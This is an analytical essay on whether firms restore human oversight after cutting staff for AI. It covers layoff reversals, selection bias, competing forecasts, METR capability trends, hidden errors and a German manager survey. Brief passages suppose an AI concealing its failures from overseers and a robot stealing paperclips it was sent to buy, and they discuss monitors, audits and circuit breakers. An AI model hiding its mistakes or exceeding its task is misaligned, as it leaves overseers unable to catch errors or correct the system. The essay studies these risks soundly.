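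Blaming AI for ordinary layoffs, a practice known as AI washing, can make reversals of automation look much more common than they are. Suppose 100 firms say they cut jobs because of AI, but 60 of them did so because orders had fallen. When business recovers, 30 of those 60 hire again. Of the 40 firms that did automate the work, four rehire people to do it. A survey would find that 34 per cent of the firms had rehired, close to the figures from Robert Half and Orgvue, even though only 10 per cent of the firms that automated had reversed the change.

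Data on job advertisements can't yet distinguish firms that are refilling jobs they had automated from firms that are simply growing. The job site Indeed's index of US postings stood at 101 in late June 2026, just above its pre-pandemic level, according to Recruiting News Network, but the index counts both kinds of posting together. To separate them, researchers would need payroll records for particular teams, including the date an AI system took over the work, and would have to follow those teams for several years.

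### Salesforce and IBM

Some large cuts have lasted. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in a 2025 podcast interview that AI agents had allowed the company to cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of them to other work, such as sales. The usual lists of AI reversals don't include Salesforce, but its cut was more than five times the 700 full-time equivalents in Klarna's well-known case, and almost ninety times the number of roles that Commonwealth Bank restored. A handful of such cases could outweigh a long list of small reversals if one counted jobs instead of companies.

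IBM appears on the lists, but the story about it is doubtful. Information Age repeats, without naming a source, the claim that IBM cut 8,000 workers in 2023 to introduce automation, found that its bots lacked empathy and judgement, and rehired some of the workers.

In May 2023, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that IBM would slow or suspend hiring for back-office roles. About 26,000 employees held such jobs, and he said he could see AI and automation replacing 30 per cent of them over five years. That is 7,800 jobs, which is probably the source of the 8,000 figure. Krishna was making a forecast, and IBM could fulfil much of it by not replacing people who left.

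Two years later, Krishna told the Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources employees, and that IBM's total employment had risen because it had hired more programmers and salespeople. Nothing in his account suggests that the human resources work went back to people, so it is a better example of a lasting cut than of a reversal. Meta is also a questionable example. 虎嗅网 lists it among companies that hired again, but the details in the article are about a second round of layoffs that Meta called off before it happened.

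### Which cases become known

Even if every published case were accurate, the proportion of reversals among them could differ greatly from the true proportion. This is selection bias, an error that arises when the cases we hear of differ systematically from those we don't. Suppose 1,000 firms cut jobs because of AI, and 100 of them later reverse the cut. The true share is 10 per cent. What an outsider sees depends on how often the press reports each kind of case:

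| Reversals reported | Lasting cuts reported | Known reversals | Known lasting cuts | Reversals among known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| 5% | 5% | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| 2% | 5% | 2 | 45 | 4% |

In the first row, nine in ten firms never reverse their automation, but a reader of the reported cases would conclude that more than half do. The error comes from the ratio between the two reporting rates. Collecting more cases without changing that ratio would not reduce the error, so 500 cases could be as misleading as 50.

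There are good reasons to expect the first row. Reporters are more likely to cover a company that replaces people with AI and then wants them back than one whose chatbot still answers the phones two years later, because the reversal is a more entertaining story. They also reuse the same few examples, which makes reversals seem more numerous. But firms also have reasons to hide reversals. Beaumont told Bussewitz that shareholders may have welcomed the cuts, so managers later have to admit quietly that the company wasn't ready. A firm may have proudly announced the original cut to investors, but it doesn't have to tell anyone when it refills 20 jobs under new titles. If most firms behave like this, the third row is closer to reality and reversals are more common than the known cases suggest.

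Surveys avoid part of this problem because managers can answer anonymously, but they have other gaps. SHL's survey, for example, covered only employed people, so it missed anyone still out of work after AI replaced them. To get a reliable rate, researchers could list every firm that announced an AI-related cut in a given month, before knowing how the cuts turned out, and ask each firm's employees a year or two later who now does the work and who checks it.

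## Whether the cases carry over to oversight of more capable AI

Even a reliable count of reversals would cover only the AI of the past few years, which made frequent and often obvious mistakes. Concerns about human oversight are mostly about later systems that will do more of a firm's work and fail less often. Whether firms would still reverse excessive cuts to human involvement depends on why they reversed the earlier ones.

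### The case that firms will keep control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best argument that these cases would carry over to more capable AI, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and to stay under human control mainly because firms have business reasons to keep it there. They write that poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense."

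When machines took over manual work, many factory employees moved to monitoring assembly lines and dealing with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a similar shift, in which people spend more of their work telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Firms will be tempted to drop the checks and let AI complete large tasks alone. But people will then have less understanding and control of what the system does, and the resulting risks give firms a reason to keep the checks. Firms also try AI on minor decisions before they trust it with important ones. If a robot is sent to buy paperclips quickly and steals them instead, its owner will switch it off and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory.

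Ford fits this account well, since it paid for expert review after defects had led to expensive recalls. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had to close, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. The essay treats safety as a cause of Waymo's success, which is plausible, but Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence. The example is therefore stronger evidence about competition when a regulator can take a dangerous firm off the road than about markets without such a regulator.

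In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor think that human review of every AI action usually becomes a rubber stamp or makes a product lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer periodic audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something unusual happens, strict limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that automatically stop the system when it crosses a safety threshold. With these measures, a firm could cut most of its routine review and still have effective oversight, so restoring only a small share of its reviewers would not always mean that its oversight was weak.

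Their optimism also extends only to a world with AI far more advanced than today's. They reject the idea of superintelligence as usually understood, and say they do not know what would come after that world. Anyone who expects AI to exceed people at nearly everything would need further reasons to accept their conclusion.

### The case that they will not

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the opposing case. It claims that firms with strict oversight would fall behind their rivals, which explains why firms would cut oversight. It also gives reasons why they might be unable to reverse the cuts.

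According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work. Employers have to take into account that employees can strike, refuse an order or leave, but this matters much less once AI can do the same work. Firms also have a growing incentive to choose AI, because they can copy a trained system for the cost of computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers of people must also comply with wage and safety rules and pay social contributions, and AI has few equivalent costs.

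The loss of skill can begin before AI can do a job. If a student expects AI to review contracts in five years, she has less reason to learn to review them now, and a law firm has less reason to teach her. The paper calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". It makes automation more likely, because the firm later finds too few trained people and has to rely on AI. Ford's managers could look for experienced engineers because companies had trained them long before anyone thought AI might review a design.

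Commonwealth Bank shows how better AI might weaken employees' ability to force a reversal. The union had a strong case because customers were still calling and someone had to answer them. If the voice bot had handled the calls well, that work would have disappeared and the roles would probably have met the bank's own definition of redundancy. The union would then have had little to argue about, even with the same contract, the same law and the same access to the tribunal.

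Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible", since companies that grow rich through AI can lobby against rules that would restrain them. Their argument is about whole societies, and they offer no measured case of a firm that tried to restore oversight and found it impossible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled for ten years, firms would have time to learn where AI fails, and students would have a reason to train for the work it cannot do.

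Both sides expect a firm that has people approve everything to lose to its competitors. They disagree about whether cheaper forms of control would be good enough, and whether a firm that abandoned those too would be worse off.

### Four conditions

A firm will probably restore oversight on its own if it sees the failure, bears enough of the cost, can find qualified people, and would not lose too much business to rivals that don't do the same. The four corporate cases met these conditions to different degrees.

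| Question | Klarna | Commonwealth Bank | Ford | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the failure visible? | Partly, through complaints | Yes, to call centre staff | Yes, but only after years | Yes, though AI's part is disputed |
| Did it hurt the firm? | Unknown | Little, until the union dispute | Yes, heavily | Yes, amount unknown |
| Were qualified people available? | Yes | Yes, still at the bank | Yes, but slow to assemble | Yes, already at Amazon |
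| Did rivals make restoration costly? | Unknown | Unlikely, for 45 roles | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did human review return? | Unknown | Not at issue | Yes | Reportedly increased for 90 days |

Conditions mostly favoured a return to human oversight. People noticed that something was wrong, and qualified staff were available in every case, although Ford needed three years to assemble enough of them. None of the cases is known to involve a firm that restored review when doing so put it at a disadvantage against cheaper rivals, which is the main concern of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Competition may even have encouraged the reversal at Ford, because car buyers can compare reliability and choose another brand. The four cases therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument under the conditions that suit it best, and hardly test it under others.

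Some errors are likely to be hard to notice in many other uses of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's internal tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A doctor notices a false alert within minutes. To find the missed cases, someone has to review the patients the tool didn't flag, and a hospital that has cut its review staff may have nobody to do that.

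Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets work badly when harm is hard to trace. After a car crash, investigators can usually establish whether the car was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds cause, so the companies have had less reason to change them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Ford's defects and Amazon's outages are more like car crashes, while an AI system that gives slightly bad financial advice to millions of people would be closer to social media.

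More capable AI might also conceal its failures. None of the systems in the four cases is known to have hidden mistakes from the people responsible, so the cases offer no evidence on how firms would cope if one did. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it. That is a reasonable answer for a firm that keeps monitoring its systems, but these methods would not help a firm that has already cut its monitoring because nothing seemed wrong.

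An organization may not correct even a visible failure if other people bear the losses. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries that competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking. Companies could leave workers or customers to bear the cost of accidents, and this competition ended when regulation made the companies pay. Robodebt lasted for years partly because its victims bore the losses. For AI that mainly harms outsiders, the precedent for correcting failures is therefore regulation, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI companies will use their wealth to prevent it.

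### As the systems improve

Most of the reversals happened because the AI was not good enough. Klarna's assistant, for example, gave generic answers, and Ford's tools missed design flaws. This reason for reversing automation should become less common as AI improves.

The research organisation METR measures the pace of improvement with the 50 per cent time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model may need only a few minutes for such a task, so the figure describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI can run unattended.

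In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

Klarna announced its recruitment drive fifteen months after it launched the assistant. Over fifteen months, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about eighteenfold. The tasks METR uses are mostly about software, so customer service bots did not necessarily improve as much. But a firm that discovers a year later that it cut too many staff can now install a newer model instead of living with the losses or bringing people back. The upgrade might fix the problem, or only the part that customers complain about. In either case, it is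 usually quicker than recruiting, and managers don't have to admit that they were wrong to remove people.

The trend is more certain than the exact horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR estimates the time people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. A tenfold increase from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than a tenfold increase from thirty minutes to five hours.

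If a model succeeds half the time, someone still has to find and discard its failures. A firm that wants to remove human review should look at much higher success rates and at its own work, where AI does less well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Firms that automate such work today may still be disappointed and reverse course, as earlier firms did.

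AI progress is uneven, which matters for oversight. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, explains that developers have made rapid gains in coding and mathematics by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. This training is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. However, METR rates the newest models' designs as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

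If this pattern continues, failures will disappear fastest from work where firms can easily see them. Mistakes will last longer in work where good results are hard to recognise, and managers will notice them later.

A simple example shows how this could affect the signal that prompts a reversal. An insurer uses AI to decide 10,000 claims a day. The AI makes an obvious error in 2 per cent of them, and the customer complains. In another 0.1 per cent, it makes an error that nobody notices for years, such as underpaying customers who don't know what they are owed. The insurer then installs a better model that makes obvious errors a tenth as often but hidden errors just as often, and later gives it five times as many claims.

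| | Claims a day | Complaints a day | Hidden errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10,000 | 200 | 10 |
| Better model | 10,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Better model, more claims | 50,000 | 100 | 50 |

Complaints fall to half their original number, so managers see an improvement and have no reason to bring back reviewers. Meanwhile, five times as many customers lose money without knowing it. Better models may make fewer hidden errors as well, and if those also fell tenfold, the insurer would have only five a day. But complaints would be the same in either case, so managers couldn't tell from them which had happened.

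### When less review is justified

Some of the decline in human review will be sensible. If AI makes so few mistakes that checking its work costs a firm more than the mistakes do, keeping all the reviewers wastes their time, and the resulting decline in review would last without being sticky.

Checking a case is worthwhile if

chance of an error × share of errors the reviewer catches × cost of an error > cost of the check.

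Suppose a firm pays €2 for each check, a reviewer catches half of all errors, and an uncaught error costs €200. If the AI gets 5 per cent of cases wrong, each check prevents €5 of losses on average and is worth paying for. If a better model gets only 1 per cent wrong, each check prevents €1 of losses on average, so the firm should stop checking. The break-even point is an error rate of 2 per cent.

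Rare disasters can change the answer. If one case in 100,000 also contains an error that costs €1 million, the expected loss per case rises by €10. A reviewer who catches half of the errors of both kinds then saves €6 per case, three times the cost of the check. At a firm that handles 100 cases a day, though, such an error would occur only about once every 1,000 days.

The calculation also depends on reviewers staying alert. If they are bored and catch only a tenth of the errors, each check saves €1.20, which is less than it costs, even with the disasters included. This is a good argument against keeping routine review simply because disasters are possible. The firm would do better to limit the €1 million loss another way, for example by holding every payment above a certain size until an expert has examined it. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for audits, restricted access and reversible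 actions serve this purpose.

Other AI systems could also do much of the checking, as Intercom's review agent already does for software. This may work very well for errors that the second system can recognise. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that human review of complex decisions may come to depend on "yet more AI-driven cognition", which would leave people formally in charge but unable to judge the result independently. Two systems trained on similar data may also miss the same error, so their agreement could be falsely reassuring.

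A firm that cuts reviewers may have matched its oversight to better AI, or it may have stopped looking for errors. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many serious errors the remaining checks catch. Firms rarely publish this, and few known failures would be consistent with either explanation.

### What German managers say they want

An experiment with German firms gives some evidence on whether managers would want human review as AI takes over more work. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, ran it within a regular business survey of the information economy and manufacturing in the summer of 2026. They contacted 11,748 firms and analysed answers from 1,435. Most people who answer this survey are chief executives or board members, and two thirds of respondents said they used AI at least several times a week.

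Rost and Stephany randomly assigned each firm to one of two versions of the questionnaire. Both asked the manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in work that entry-level employees usually do. In one version, which 730 firms answered, the tasks were standardised, such as maintaining data or answering recurring customer questions. In the other, which 705 firms answered, tasks such as preparing individual recommendations required judgement and knowledge of the context. Because the assignment was random, differences between the two groups' answers can be attributed to the task description.

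The managers then rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how likely their firm would be to use AI instead of hiring someone and how important it would be for a person to critically review the AI's results.

| Question | Average for standardised tasks | Effect of a complex task |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of using AI instead of hiring | 3.21 | −0.54 |
| Importance of human review | 4.32 | +0.15 |

Task complexity made managers clearly less willing to choose AI, but it had only a small effect on how much they valued review, because they already valued it highly for the simplest tasks. This is mildly encouraging for the view that oversight will survive. If managers wanted review only where AI struggles, they should have rated it much lower for standardised tasks. Managers whose firms used more kinds of AI also rated review as slightly more important, although this correlation could have many explanations.

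However, people can call review important and still not do it. The software team at Atomic Object agreed that a person should always check the riskiest changes, but abandoned the practice within weeks under deadline pressure. Rost and Stephany did not ask managers how many hours of review they would pay for, or whether they would keep it if a competitor went without it.

The managers' hiring plans are less encouraging. Before they read about the imagined task, they said how they expected AI to affect hiring over the next two years. Most expected no effect, but 31.3 per cent expected AI to reduce hiring of entry-level employees, while 5.5 per cent expected an increase. For experienced employees, the figures were 24.9 and 10.1 per cent. These answers contradicted Rost and Stephany's prediction that firms would increase their hiring of experienced employees, partly because someone has to supervise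 the AI. Existing employees could take on the reviewing if AI frees enough of their time. But hiring fewer beginners would add to the shortage of future reviewers that Catalini, Hui and Wu predict.

Among firms whose revenue had fallen and which expected it to fall again, 41 per cent thought AI would reduce their hiring of experienced employees, compared with 22.6 per cent of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline in revenue. The firms with falling revenue may have confused the effects of AI with those of weak sales. The figures are still a reason to doubt that firms would pay for extra reviewers in a downturn, however important they think review is.

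The managers reported only preferences and expectations, and Rost and Stephany did not observe what the firms later did. The imagined task involved new capacity, so no manager had to decide whether to bring back reviewers the firm had already lost. The experiment also varied the difficulty of the work but left each manager to imagine how good the AI was. A manager who pictured a chatbot that often makes things up would want a person to check it, but might answer differently after two years in which no one had noticed a mistake.
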